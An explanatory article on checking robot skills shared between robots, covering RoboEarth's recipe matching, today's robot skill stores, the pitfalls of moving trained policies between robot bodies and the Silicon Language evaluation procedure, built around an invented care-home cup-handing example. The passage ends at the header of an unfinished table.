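# Checking a shared robot skill before another robot runs it, and what carries over to AI model weights

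## What robots share, from RoboEarth to today's skill stores

In robotics, skill sharing means storing what one robot can do so that other robots can download it instead of learning the task again. European researchers began building a system for this, called RoboEarth, in late 2009. Since December 2025, several companies have opened online stores where robot owners can install skills such as a dance, a receptionist program or a drink-fetching routine. Developers have often worked on a different robot from the one that will run their skill, so somebody has to decide whether to let it run. If that decision is wrong, the robot's movements can hurt people. AI developers face a related choice when they download one another's trained models.

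### Terms

A skill is a stored description or program that lets a robot perform a task, such as handing over a cup. Many skills today are policies. A policy is a function, usually a trained neural network, that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. In symbols,

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(o_t)$$

At each moment $t$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ takes in an observation $o_t$ (for example, camera images and joint angles) and returns an action $a_t$, such as a target angle for every joint. The robot repeats this many times a second. The subscript $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour.

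Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes $\theta$. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour when loaded with it, so a developer can share a modification without sharing the whole model. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements.

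Embodiment means a robot's physical make-up: its shape, mass, joints, sensors and motors. The formula above doesn't include it, and this causes much of the difficulty with sharing. The same action, such as turning the elbow ten degrees, moves the hand further on a longer arm and hits harder with a heavier one. The weights suit the body or bodies that supplied the training data.

Safety engineers also distinguish a hazard from a risk. In ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machinery, a hazard is a potential source of harm, while risk combines the probability of that harm with its severity. Hot tea is a hazard in any robot's gripper. The risk depends on how often the gripper lets go too early, how hot the tea is and who is sitting underneath. A new skill can raise the risk without adding a hazard, for example if the robot now hands out tea forty times a day instead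 of four.

### Recipes, motions and general policies

Robots share information in roughly three forms, which differ in how much a receiver can learn by looking at the file.

A recipe is a list of steps that a person can read and object to. RoboEarth's version, the action recipe, lists the steps of a task and what each step needs. The receiving robot carries them out with its own software.

A recorded or trained motion is a specific routine, such as a dance or a boxing sequence. The simplest files contain joint angles over time. Files for legged robots more often contain a small policy that reproduces the movement while keeping the robot upright. A video of the motion gives viewers a fairly good idea of what the robot will attempt, but not of how well it will do on a wet floor.

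General policies, mainly vision-language-action models, respond to whatever the cameras show and a person types. No video covers everything such a policy may do, and nobody can yet read its behaviour from its weights the way one reads a recipe, so most of the checking has to happen by other means.

These categories can overlap, since a robot maker can wrap a general policy in a recipe-like list of steps. The stores also tend to call everything a skill or an app. How to check a download depends on which categories it contains, so it helps to find that out first.

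### RoboEarth's three layers

Waibel, Beetz and colleagues (2011), in *A World Wide Web for Robots*, explained their system using an imagined hospital room. Programmers have taught robot A to bring a patient a drink. It logs where it found the bottle, errors in the map and which attempts failed, then uploads the log. Later, robot B, which has different hardware and may be in a different room, downloads the log to do the same job. The download may not be enough for B to repeat the task, and the researchers treated it as a prior, a starting point that B corrects as it goes.

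The top layer of the system was a server with a database of objects, environments and action recipes. The entry for a bottle, for example, gave its dimensions, linked to a file that let a camera system recognise it, and recorded where and when a robot had last seen it. A reasoning service on the same server could check whether robot B had the sensors and abilities that robot A's recipe required.

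The middle layer consisted of generic software components that ran on each robot but did not depend on its hardware. One fetched the recipe, put the steps in order, matched "the bottle" in the text to a bottle in the camera image and monitored for problems. If the robot met an obstacle it could not get around, this component requested help from a person. Another component kept two copies of a model of the surroundings. The copy on the robot updated tens of times a second and the copy in the database at most once a second, so the robot would still have a current model of the room if the network connection was bad. Keeping two copies is one of the few parts of the design that directly address safe operation.

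At the bottom sat the robot-specific functions, with standard names such as MoveTo, Grasp and Detect. A robot with wheels that roll in any direction and a robot with an ordinary drive each had its own code behind MoveTo, and the same recipe could call either. (Waibel and colleagues reserved the word "skill" for these low-level functions. The stores now use it for the whole downloadable task.)

The recipe supplied the plan, which the receiving robot turned into movement. The shared model of an object could include physical numbers for where to grasp it and how hard, but how fast an arm swung depended on code that the robot's own engineers had written for that arm.

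The drink-serving recipe has five steps: drive to the bottle, grasp it, drive to within reach of the bed, reach to a point above the bed, and open the gripper. No step confirms that the patient has hold of the bottle before the gripper opens. A given robot's own gripper code might include such a check, but the recipe does not require it. Someone reviewing the recipe could notice this in a minute and add a line, but there is no comparable way to find a missing step by reading a trained network.

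### What the demonstrators did

Waibel and colleagues built three demonstrators. In the first, robots from Stuttgart and Eindhoven took turns finding their way through a 6-by-8-metre maze divided into 48 square fields. The Stuttgart robots had four wheels and the Eindhoven robots three, and their software was incompatible. The robots shared five functions: move one metre forward, back, left or right, and detect a blocked field.

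The robots learned the route with Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with a value for each move from each field. The textbook update after a move is

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $s$ is the current field, $a$ the move, $s'$ the field where the robot ends up and $r$ the reward, which in the maze was a small penalty for moving. The constant $\alpha$ sets how fast the values change, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get. The first robot moved at random and noted the obstacles around it. When it reached the target, it updated the whole table and uploaded it. Each later robot downloaded the latest table, used it to guide its moves, improved it and uploaded it again. After several rounds the values settled and every robot took the shortest path.

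With 48 fields and four moves, the shared skill is at most 192 numbers, few enough for a person to check by hand. The experiment also almost entirely avoided the problem of differences between robots' bodies, since "one metre forward" means the same thing for a robot with three wheels as for one with four.

In the second demonstrator, a robot had to serve a drink in a mock hospital room. It could already move, perceive and build maps, but it had no information about the room, its objects or the task. It received the written command "ServeADrink" and downloaded the recipe for the task, a map, the approximate positions of objects from earlier trials, and models of the cupboard, the bed and the bottle. The map was partly out of date, but the robot could still use the bottle's old position to decide where to look first. Because the model of the bed gave its dimensions, the robot needed to see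 only one side to mark out the space the rest of the bed occupied.

The third comes closest to the problem of passing a skill to a robot with different abilities. A compliant arm, which gives way when something pushes against it, opened the doors and drawers of a cupboard. It started with an initial estimate of how a door swings, pulled, measured how far the door forced it off the planned path, and corrected the estimate. This produced a small model of the door, including its radius and the position of its hinge axis. A second robot with less accurate sensing downloaded the model and used it to open the door.

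The second robot moved open-loop, following a path computed in advance without correcting it along the way. This worked because the model was right for that kind of cupboard. With a jammed hinge, or a child's fingers in the gap, it would have had less information than the first robot, because the sensing that the first robot had relied on to learn the motion did not transfer.

*Representation and Exchange of Knowledge About Actions, Objects, and Environments* (Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of the combined system on two real robots, a PR2 and an Amigo. The robots worked at separate sites, in mock hospital rooms with different layouts but the same type of cabinet. Each had to drive to the cabinet, open it, take out a drink and hand it to a patient in bed. The first robot had no model of how the cabinet door moved, so it estimated the door's joint and uploaded the estimate.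 The second had no compliant arm and, according to the paper, could not have opened the door without that upload. Finding the recipe and checking its requirements against the PR2's self-description, which listed 158 components, took about 1.4 seconds. The check showed that models for recognising the bottle and the bed were missing, and the system fetched them.

All this is good evidence that robots with different bodies can use each other's knowledge, but very little evidence of how reliably they do so. Tenorth and colleagues thought a quantitative evaluation "hardly possible", arguing that a measure like execution time mostly reflects the hardware. Neither paper gives a number of trials or a failure rate.

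### What RoboEarth's authors wrote about safety

In the 2011 paper's section on open issues, Waibel and colleagues expected that a global open network would worsen existing legal, moral, privacy and safety problems and create "new and unexpected risks". They set the matter aside because these risks were "currently dwarfed by the technical challenges". That seems a fair judgement for 2011, when few robots could have downloaded a dangerous skill and carried it out.

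According to the paper, the database services can help determine which data "can be safely reused on what type of robot". "Safely" here appears to refer to compatibility, meaning whether the robot has the parts and functions that the data depend on. The paper doesn't describe a test for harm.

Two years later Tenorth and colleagues asked whether a rating system based on robots' experiences could ensure the quality and safety of the database's contents, and whether it would need human moderators. They wrote that the current version did not yet address these questions, and that a usable crowdsourced database would need answers to many such questions. Their one suggestion was that robots might rate downloads automatically and upload records of how a task went. They also acknowledged that their existing compatibility check could find missing components but could not guarantee that the task would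 succeed.

RoboEarth could check whether a recipe fitted a robot, but it had no procedure for validating the recipe's safety and left that problem to later work.

### From recipes to weights

Recipes were symbolic and could not describe low-level motions, accelerations or forces, a limitation that mattered more to robotics researchers than safety did. A downloaded recipe could combine a robot's existing actions in a new order, but it could not add an action that the robot's own code was unable to perform. Tenorth and colleagues said they wanted to close this gap.

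Sharing the movements themselves looked unpromising in 2013. Markus Waibel wrote in Robohub's *Robot learning in the cloud* (2013) that raw trajectories and motor parameters were often too specific to one robot's hardware to exchange. Maps, object models and door models transferred well, so the knowledge robots could share was mostly about the world, which is the same for every robot.

Neural networks changed this, because one network can train on data from many different robots at once. The best-known early attempt is Open X-Embodiment, a 2023 collaboration of 21 institutions that pooled more than a million recorded episodes from 22 robots. The researchers trained existing Google models on a mixture of the data. In laboratories with only small datasets, one of these models succeeded about 50% more often on average than the method each laboratory had developed for its own robot.

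That is a real gain from other robots' experience, but two limitations matter to anyone receiving a skill. First, the collaboration did not align the coordinate frames of the different datasets, so the same network output could produce very different motions on different robots, and the network had to infer from the images which robot it was controlling. Second, the tests used robots that were already in the training data, and the researchers said they had not studied generalisation to new robots.

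Later systems transferred whole tasks between robots that differed more. In September 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its Gemini Robotics 1.5 model could carry out tasks on Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, that had been demonstrated only on ALOHA 2, a table-top robot with two arms. It also reported transfer in the other direction. Here too the model had trained on data from both robots, though on different tasks. The result supports the claim that a skill can transfer between two robots when the model has trained on data from both, but not that it would transfer to a care home's robot that appears in nobody's training data.

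By 2026, moving a skill from one robot body to another had become a product feature. The Chinese robot maker LimX Dynamics sells a set of development tools called Skill Studio. According to 智东西's *逐际动力最新发布技能商城，5分钟就能教会机器人新动作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the tools support five configurations of the company's robots, from full humanoids to a pair of arms on a wheeled base, and let developers adapt a skill from one configuration to another. One of the tools, Flux, is probably the FluxVLA Engine, which LimX Dynamics (2026) released in April as open-source software for building vision-language-action models. The news report gives no success rates for skills moved between bodies.

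With RoboEarth, the receiver's own engineers wrote the robot's movements. Today the movements come with the download, but a person can read less of the package than before, only a title, a description and perhaps a video.

### The stores

In 2013, Waibel doubted that an app store would drive cloud robotics. He argued that app stores need many users and developers on a common platform, which robotics lacked. Most of the stores that have opened so far get around this by serving a single maker's robots.

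Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, began a public beta of its store in December 2025. *China's Unitree Robotics Launches Public Beta Testing* (Liao, 2025) describes four parts: a user area, a library of actions, a collection of datasets and a centre for developers. Owners connected their robots through a phone app and installed an action with one click. The three actions in the beta were Funny Actions, Twist Dance and Bruce Lee. Users could also upload dance and martial-arts models they had trained, for others to download to their own robots. eWeek's *Unitree Launches the World's First Robot App Store* adds that Unitree promised rewards to exceptional developers.

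The store opened fully on 7 May 2026 under the name UniStore. It worked with only one model, the G1 humanoid, and required a minimum version of the robot's system software, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree opens UniStore platform to accelerate humanoid robot app ecosystem* (2026). These compatibility conditions resemble RoboEarth's but are much simpler because there is only one body to match. Neither CnTechPost nor Liao mentions any review of an action before other people can install it. Humanoid.guide's *Unitree launches humanoid robot motion App Store for robot skills* points out that a report by the trade paper Digitimes also described neither review procedures nor requirements for testing in simulation. The only relevant feature reported is that developers can give their actions version numbers, according to a vendor's blog post, RoboStore's *Unitree Launches Public Beta of Its App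 Store for G1 Humanoid Robots*. An operator would need at least those numbers to go back to an earlier version.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, launched its store a day before Unitree's full opening. The store serves Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot that costs $299 to $449. Axios' *Hugging Face launches robot app store* (2026) counted about 200 apps at launch, including cooking assistants, apps that work like baby monitors, and a tracker that watches its owner work and alerts them when their attention drifts. Anyone can add an app. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, built an office receptionist in under two hours, and an AI agent can write apps for people who don't program. Axios describes no check before an app is listed. A small desktop robot is unlikely to injure anyone by moving, so the bigger concern is what its camera records. But a silent failure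 would also matter in an app used as a baby monitor, however small the robot is.

LimX opened its Skill Store on 30 November 2026 at an event in Shenzhen. It is the most relevant of the three because LimX demonstrated it with a skill for fetching and handing over water. The founder, Zhang Wei, told a robot to pass him the water from a table, and it could not. He then added the skill from the store, which took about a minute to deploy, according to 金融界's *让飞轮转起来！逐际动力LIMX DAY 2026发布技能商城、技能工坊与X-World生态基金* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The robot then picked up the water and gave it to him.

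LimX is also the only one of the three whose launch coverage mentions a check. In 快科技's *机器人也能像手机一样装技能！逐际动力人形机器人现场学会取水递水* (2026), a Chinese technology news item, the company says that a developer's skill can go on sale once it is complete and verified, and then be distributed to many robots. The item does not specify who verifies the skill, on which robot, over how many attempts or against what standard. "Verification" could mean that an engineer watched the skill work once or that it went through a serious test programme.

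The company told 快科技 that Oli, its full-size humanoid, adjusts its posture as it grasps the water and holds it securely before offering it. Like RoboEarth's recipe fifteen years earlier, the public description does not mention the other person's grip.

| Store | Opened | Robots | Who can add skills | Check before listing, as described in launch coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniStore | Beta December 2025, full opening May 2026 | Unitree G1 | Unitree and users | None described. Minimum system version for compatibility |
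| Hugging Face's store | May 2026 | Reachy Mini | Anyone | None described |
| LimX Skill Store | November 2026 | LimX robots, including Oli and Luna | LimX and users | A skill must pass verification, with no details given |

Unitree and Hugging Face may well have listing rules even though launch coverage doesn't mention them, because journalists at a launch write about demonstrations such as dancing, and listing rules tend to be in developer agreements. A prospective buyer should ask each company for its rules in writing. Until the company answers, it is sensible to assume that a listing shows only that somebody uploaded the skill and, in LimX's case, that the skill passed a test whose contents are unknown.

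The LimX launch suggests that checking may come under pressure as skills become faster to make. Zhang told the audience that Skill Studio can learn a two- to three-minute motion from a phone video, usually in less than ten minutes of training, and that similar work used to take up to two weeks. If a new motion takes ten minutes to make and a careful trial takes a day, developers will produce skills much faster than anyone can test them.

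The other is how the company measures success. LimX proposes a figure it calls robot net value:

$$\text{RNV} = (\text{robot hours} \times \text{hourly wage for the job}) - (\text{attendant hours} \times \text{attendant's wage})$$

金融界 reports that LimX treats a net value above zero as the first condition for commercial use. If a robot works ten hours at a job that pays $20 an hour, and a person paid $25 an hour minds it for four of those hours, the net value is $200 minus $100, or $100. Without the attendant, it would be $200. It is reasonable to count labour costs, since a robot that needs constant minding is not much use. But the formula includes the attendant only as an expense, even though that person is also the one who can press the stop button.

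### An invented case: the cup-handing policy

Suppose a developer trains a policy to hand a cup to a person, using a light robot arm fixed to a table with the person seated across from it. The policy takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs arm movements. It works well in this setup, and the developer puts it in a skill store.

A company that runs 1,000 mobile robots in care homes wants to use the cup-handover skill. Its robots are heavier than the arm used in training, stand on wheels and have higher cameras. They would hand cups to residents, some of whom have weak hands or poor sight, or are half asleep. Each robot would make 20 handovers a day. The company has the weights, the store's description and whatever notes the developer chose to include.

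Together the robots would make 20,000 handovers a day. If one handover in 100,000 scalded a resident, this would happen about every five days across the fleet. A single robot making 20 handovers a day would run for nearly 14 years on average before it scalded anyone, and its owner would reasonably call it safe.

That estimate assumes that failures are independent, like those caused by a resident sneezing at the wrong moment. Some failures will not be independent, because all 1,000 robots would run the same weights. If the policy lets go too early whenever the cup and tablecloth are both white, it will do so in every care home with white cups and tablecloths, starting on the first morning.

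## Matching a skill to the robot that will run it

Someone has to check whether the cup-handing policy can work on the care company's robots before judging whether it is safe. RoboEarth automated this check for recipes, and its method is still good. Trained weights lack most of the information the method needs, so developers have to supply it separately, and some leave parts of it out.

### How RoboEarth matched recipes to robots

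Capability matching means comparing what a skill requires with what the receiving robot has. RoboEarth used the Semantic Robot Description Language for this, a formal vocabulary for a robot's parts and abilities. Each robot had a self-model in that language. According to Tenorth and colleagues, the self-model covered how the robot's links and joints connect, where its sensors and motors sit, which parts form a unit such as a gripper, and what software it has, such as object recognition.

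The recipe's writer listed some requirements directly, such as the models for recognising the bottle and the bed. Others came from the kind of action. RoboEarth arranged its roughly 130 classes of action in a tree, and a requirement attached to one class applied to every class below it. *The RoboEarth language*, by Tenorth, Perzylo and colleagues, gives two examples: every Reaching action requires a robot that can move its arm, and every Translation action requires a moving base and navigation. Someone who wrote "reach to a point above the bed" therefore didn't have to add that the robot needed an arm. A recipe also took on the requirements of its sub-actions, so ServeADrink included those of GraspBottle, which was a recipe with its own steps.

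Rules written in Prolog, a programming language for logical inference, then compared the two sides. A robot had a capability if its own description listed it, if the description of its model listed it, or if the robot had everything the capability depended on. For an action $A$ and a robot $R$, the rules amount to

$$\text{Missing}(A,R) = \text{Required}(A) \setminus \text{Available}(R)$$

$$A \text{ is feasible on } R \iff \text{Missing}(A,R) = \varnothing$$

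In words, take everything the action and its sub-actions require and remove everything the robot has. If nothing is left, the action is feasible.

The comparison could also accept a more specific kind of component than the one a plan named. In the researchers' example, a robot with a laser scanner and a stereo camera requests a plan for fetching water. The plan requires navigation, object recognition and an "environment map", and at first only the map appears to be missing. RoboEarth's tree of concepts lists 2D and 3D laser maps as kinds of environment map, so either would do. The 3D map requires a tilting scanner, which this robot lacks, but the 2D map requires only a laser scanner, so the system selects it. The search continues until nothing is missing or no alternatives remain.

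Matching the drink-serving recipe to the PR2 took under a second and a half, and the download took another one or two seconds, so there is no reason to skip the check. A match doesn't guarantee success, because the rules detect a missing part only if somebody recorded that the action needs it. If nobody recorded that a handover needs a gripper strong enough for a full mug, a robot with a weak gripper passes. In the slightly simplified rules printed in the paper, a capability with no listed dependencies even counts as available on every robot, so a description that omits dependencies is more likely to pass.

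The approach is still in use for skills written as program code. *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026) describes a system that adapts concepts from the same line of work. When a skill calls a function that the receiving robot can't perform, the system looks for a compatible function and substitutes it. A small language model may suggest further capabilities, but the system checks them against its existing constraints before adding them.

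### Why weights are harder to match

The steps of a recipe have names to which requirements can be attached, but the weights $\theta$ are unlabelled numbers. A reader can't tell from them that the policy needs an arm, or how long the arm must be. Any robot with enough memory can load the file, run it and get plausible-looking numbers out.

Those numbers are also one step removed from movement. A controller, a fast feedback loop on the robot, turns each command into motor torque. Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, put the policy's rate at 10 to 50 commands a second and the controller's at 500 to 1,000. A standard controller computes

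$$\tau = K(q^{*} - q) + D(\dot{q}^{*} - \dot{q}) + \tau_{\text{ff}}$$

Here $q^{*}$ is the joint position that the policy commands and $q$ is the actual position. The dotted symbols are the corresponding velocities, and $\tau_{\text{ff}}$ compensates for gravity and similar effects. $K$ is the stiffness and $D$ is the damping. Doubling the stiffness doubles the pull produced by a given position error. $K$ and $D$ are settings of the robot's controller, so they aren't shared along with the weights.

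In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured how much such differences matter. They trained a policy to move a box from the floor to a desk with a Franka Research 3 arm, and it succeeded in 98% of attempts. On a second arm of the same model, with the same controller, success fell to 18%. One arm dated from 2022 and the other from 2024. They attributed the difference to wear, manufacturing variation and details such as cable tension. When they replayed one recorded movement on both arms, the average position error was 6.3 mm on the first and 32.6 mm on the second.

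This result comes from one pair of arms and one task, so a drop of 80 percentage points may not be typical. Still, a company with 1,000 nominally identical robots can't assume that a skill that matches one of them will match the other 999.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues propose a policy that predicts how far the hand should move and a small linear model, fitted to each robot, that converts that displacement into a command. Fitting the linear model takes about a minute of random movement, and it keeps adjusting while the robot works. With this method, success on the second arm was 84%. Calibrating the care company's whole fleet would take only about 17 robot-hours. But the developer has to choose this design before training, since it changes what the policy learns to predict.

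Transfer between different models of robot is harder still, though it is improving quickly. When Lee and colleagues trained a conventional policy only on data from a UR5 arm and ran it on the Franka, it never managed to sweep a cloth aside, because the arm kept falling short. Their own method succeeded 92% of the time. In March 2026, *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* called transfer with no data from the target robot "impractically difficult". By November, *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* reported 80.2% average success across five unfamiliar arms in simulation. On the same test, general-purpose policies scored close to zero, and earlier methods designed for such transfer reached at most 33.0%. The paper's policy works from the positions of objects relative to the hand and receives no information about the robot's joints.

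A skill's success on one new robot is also weak evidence that it will work on the next. In simulated trials in *PointPilot* (2026), the existing policy X-VLA picked up a roller every time on ALOHA, 79% of the time on an ARX arm and 21% on a Piper arm. It had not trained on the ARX or Piper arms.

Some mismatches remain even after every number is converted correctly. Yang and colleagues tested two ways of wiping a surface. With a soft controller, pressing into the surface worked in 80% to 90% of trials, while cautiously tracing it worked in only 15% to 25%. With a stiff controller, tracing worked in 75% to 85% of trials, but pressing produced excessive force. A handover also involves contact, so a similar mismatch could occur there. If the developer's arm was soft, the cup policy may have learned to let go when the arm yields to a tug. On a stiffer robot, the same tug would barely move the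 arm, and the robot would keep holding the cup while the resident pulled.

### What the developer has to declare

*Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, argues that reusing skills at scale requires a shared vocabulary to describe a skill's preconditions, its expected effects and the robots it suits. Until developers agree on one, a company receiving a policy should ask for at least the following.

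- The number of cameras, where they sit, their angles and their lenses. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites an evaluation in which changes of viewpoint cut success from over 90% to below 30%. Newer policies can do better: in *VersaCamVLA* (2026), the general policy π0.5 lost 16 percentage points at unfamiliar camera positions, and a model designed for varying cameras lost less than one.
- Where the robot's base stood. *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) cites a finding that an offset of about 3 cm halved the success of a policy trained with a fixed base. A robot on wheels will often park further off than that.
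- What the gripper looks like, with a photograph. *Cloak* (2026) identifies the visual difference between grippers as the decisive obstacle when vision-language-action models move to a new robot.
- The control rate. Lee and colleagues doubled it from 15 to 30 commands a second, and the conventional policy's success rate dropped by 48%. The arm had half the time to carry out each command and fell short.
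- The type of controller and its stiffness. Raising the stiffness by half took the same policy from 98% to 0%, because the arm overshot the box every time. Halving it left 25%.
- The payload, meaning the weights of the objects the robot lifted in training. When the box went from 90 to 530 grams, the policy gripped it and never managed to lift it. An empty plastic cup and a full mug differ by about as much.
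- The order, units and meaning of the action numbers, including which gripper value means open.

The last item is less obvious than it sounds. Hugging Face's *Normalization statistics*, a documentation page for the π0 family of vision-language-action models, shows what a usable declaration looks like. The first six numbers in each command are the left arm's joint angles in radians, and the seventh is its gripper position, where 0 is fully open and 1 is fully closed. The rate for Franka arms is 20 commands a second. But for DROID, a widely used setup with the same make of arm, the first seven numbers are joint speeds and the rate is 15 a second. A receiver who knew only that the policy was "for a Franka" could send speeds to a controller built for angles.

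Gripper conventions vary too. The Hugging Face model card *π0.5-DROID fine-tuned on the bussing task* tells users to leave the flip_gripper setting off, because the policy was trained on the gripper values as originally recorded. The wrong setting swaps "hold" and "release". A test with an empty cup would reveal this immediately, and a company should run it before anyone sits down in front of the robot.

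### How one wrong scaling value changes the motion

Many policies output numbers between −1 and 1, which software then converts into physical quantities. A common conversion is

$$a = q_{01} + \frac{\hat{a}+1}{2}\,(q_{99} - q_{01})$$

The policy's output is $\hat{a}$ and the physical command is $a$. The values $q_{01}$ and $q_{99}$ are the 1st and 99th percentiles of that kind of movement in the training data. As *FAN* (2026) points out, these percentiles define the policy's coordinate system, so changing them changes which physical command a given output produces.

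A model trained on several datasets can come with a table for each. In a code example on Hugging Face for OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, the user picks the table by typing its name. The values below are for movement along the x axis, rounded to four decimal places. They come from the configuration file of an OpenVLA-based model on Hugging Face.

| Table | $q_{01}$ | $q_{99}$ | Command when the output is +1 | Command when the output is 0 |
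|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −0.0287 | 0.0283 | 0.0283 | −0.0002 |
| Berkeley UR5 | −0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 | 0 |
| Berkeley Fanuc | −0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 |
| BC-Z | −0.0922 | 0.0763 | 0.0763 | −0.0080 |

The file gives no units. If the values are in metres, the same output moves the hand 10 mm with the Fanuc table and 76 mm with the BC-Z table, in the same fraction of a second. With the BC-Z table, an output of zero would also move the hand 8 mm backwards at every step. At ten steps a second, a robot that should be holding a cup still in front of someone would pull it away at 8 cm a second.

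The wrong table can even reverse a movement. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Scale Decomposition in Action Representation*, describe this for Bridge and UR5 data, and the same configuration file supplies numbers to check it with. On the z axis, Bridge runs from −0.0261 to 0.0402, so its midpoint is about 0.0070. Suppose the policy means to raise the hand by 0.005. This is below the midpoint, so the output is slightly negative:

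$$\hat{a} = \frac{0.005 - 0.0070}{0.0331} \approx -0.061$$

The UR5 table runs from −0.02 to 0.02 on this axis. It converts −0.061 to about −0.0012, so the hand moves down 1.2 mm instead of up 5 mm. The policy works correctly, and inspecting its weights would not reveal the problem.

Sometimes the receiver doesn't get the table of normalization statistics. In Hugging Face's *I would like to know the normalization parameters of the base model*, a user who wanted to run π0.5 in different software could not find the statistics in the released files, and asked whether those of another, fine-tuned version would do for testing. They might be good enough for a test on a computer, but using them on a robot means guessing how far the arm will move.

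### Silicon Language's packets and rules

RoboEarth's check stopped once it had found the parts a recipe needed. In October 2026, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Silicon Language*, proposed a system in which the receiving robot also adapts a download to its own body and tries it out before adopting it. Robots exchange knowledge packets, each with three parts:

$$KP = (H, B, M)$$

The header $H$ identifies the producer and version, lists what the packet depends on and where it applies, and includes a fitness score based on other robots' reviews. The body $B$ contains the knowledge, which may be a movement policy, a map, a recognition model, a sequence of processing steps or a learning strategy. The metadata $M$ records the training episodes, the environment, the source robot's hardware and the change in performance since the previous version.

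The paper's main example is a behaviour for following a vehicle through dust. It comes from Taurus, a 500 kg transport robot that steers like a car, and goes to Di-Ting, a 200 kg inspection robot that steers by driving its left and right wheels at different speeds. The packet requires a lidar (a laser distance sensor) with at least 16 channels and 10 scans a second. The packet's body has nine processing stages, one of which sets the robot's speed according to the distance to the vehicle ahead, for example 2.5 m/s at 7 metres.

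The packet separates safety rules from safety parameters, which is probably the paper's most useful idea. The rules stay the same on every robot: an emergency stop overrides every other command, a minimum stopping distance takes priority over speed, and the robot stops after losing the vehicle for three seconds. Parameters such as top speed, the stopping distance in metres and the controller settings depend on the robot's body, so the receiver's software recomputes them. The new values must be at least as conservative as the publisher's, and the receiver then tests them.

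A short calculation shows why the parameters can't simply be copied. A robot that brakes at a constant rate $a$ from speed $v$ needs $v/a$ seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed while doing so. Its stopping distance is therefore

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A robot moving at 2.5 m/s stops in about 3.1 metres if it brakes at 1.0 m/s², but needs 6.25 metres if it brakes at 0.5 m/s². Taurus uses a stop distance of 5 metres, which is enough for the first robot and 1.25 metres too short for the second. Any delay before braking lengthens both distances, by 1.25 metres for each half second.

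The two rates are the maximum accelerations that Liu and colleagues list for Taurus and Di-Ting. They don't list braking rates, so the calculation assumes that each robot brakes as hard as it accelerates. Di-Ting also has a top speed of 1.0 m/s, from which it would stop within a metre. Copying the 5 metres to Di-Ting would then do no harm, as long as its lower speed limit also applies. Whether one value is conservative depends on the others, so checking each number separately against the publisher's can miss a dangerous combination.

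Rules and parameters can also overlap. "Stop after three seconds" is a rule that contains a number. A robot moving at 2.5 m/s would cover 7.5 metres in those three seconds before it began to brake, and one moving at 1.0 m/s would cover 3 metres. The paper also gives several top speeds for the behaviour on Taurus: 5.0 m/s in the configuration, 5.56 m/s in the safety parameters and 6.0 m/s at the end of the speed table. An engineer who has to choose a value "at least as conservative" would first need to find out which one is the limit.

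### The four-step evaluation

Di-Ting's software doesn't rely on the publisher's claims about a packet. It runs four steps.

1. Pre-screening compares the packet's conditions, environment and hardware with the receiver's own, and rejects clear mismatches before anyone spends time on a trial.
2. Translation adapts the packet to the receiver. For weights this may mean loading them directly or training a small adapter. For a processing sequence, the software rebuilds the steps for the robot's own sensors and wheels.
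3. The trial starts in a simulator. If the packet passes, a limited trial on the real robot follows, with the number of attempts and the pass criteria fixed in advance.
4. The verdict is "usable", "partially usable" or "unusable". Safety is a separate gate, so a packet that fails it is unusable however fast or efficient it is.

The receiver then phases in an accepted packet. If the old and new versions have the same structure, such as two sets of weights for the same network, the software can mix them and gradually increase the new version's share. Otherwise, the skill runs first in shadow mode, then within a limited scope, then fully. If performance falls below preset criteria, the software restores the previous version.

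Mixing weights calls for some caution because a half-and-half mix of two policies is a third policy, and testing the downloaded version alone gives little evidence about how the mix will behave. Shadow mode is easier to justify for a robot that hands people hot drinks.

### What happened in the 30-day deployment

Liu and colleagues deployed the system for 30 days at an above-ground laboratory in Yulin, China, that simulates an underground coal mine. Software on the two robots encoded and translated three capabilities: following a person, following a vehicle through dust, and recognising slopes and drops. Operators copied the files between the robots because the planned transfer protocol was not yet running. People also set the goals and acceptance criteria, supervised the real-world trials and could trigger the emergency stop at any time.

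For the vehicle-following packet, Di-Ting completed the pre-screening and the translation. The team also ran a preliminary real-world trial, but its detailed logs were not available for the paper, so Liu and colleagues report no verdict from the receiver. Their published measurements come from Taurus, which already had the skill, and cover five recordings totalling 1,037 seconds and 771.9 metres. Four were made on an outdoor sand road, including one in which the robot stood still, and the fifth on a factory floor. None was made in the simulated mine, where the robots did not follow the vehicle stably with this behaviour.

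The operator marked one run as failed because Taurus lost the vehicle ahead and a person had to intervene. Nobody labelled the other three moving runs as successes or failures, so the paper gives no success rate. The recordings also don't show how often Taurus came too close to the vehicle. Project records show that adapting a capability took hours instead of days, but according to the paper, the older figures include building skills from scratch.

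Adoption rollback, the automatic return to the previous version after a bad download, never ran in the recorded trials. The only recorded safety stop happened while Di-Ting was using its own person-following skill. As the robot went downhill, its estimate of the ground tilted, so the software treated the lower part of the person's body as ground and removed it. The remaining part was too small to count as a human. The robot lost track of its guide, failed to find the person again and stopped.

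The team also stored this failure as a packet, to warn Taurus that a robot that usually works on slopes steeper than about 8 degrees should not blindly copy the original height threshold for removing the ground. A warning like this is much easier to share than a skill, since the receiver only has to check one condition. It would be good for the skill stores to record failures this way too.

Silicon Language gives the care company a sensible order of work, but there is no evidence yet that its procedure stops a bad skill, because no completed evaluation by a receiver has been published.

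### The decision for the cup-handing policy

Suppose the developer's notes and the care company's own records contain the following (all invented).

| | Developer's setup | Care robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
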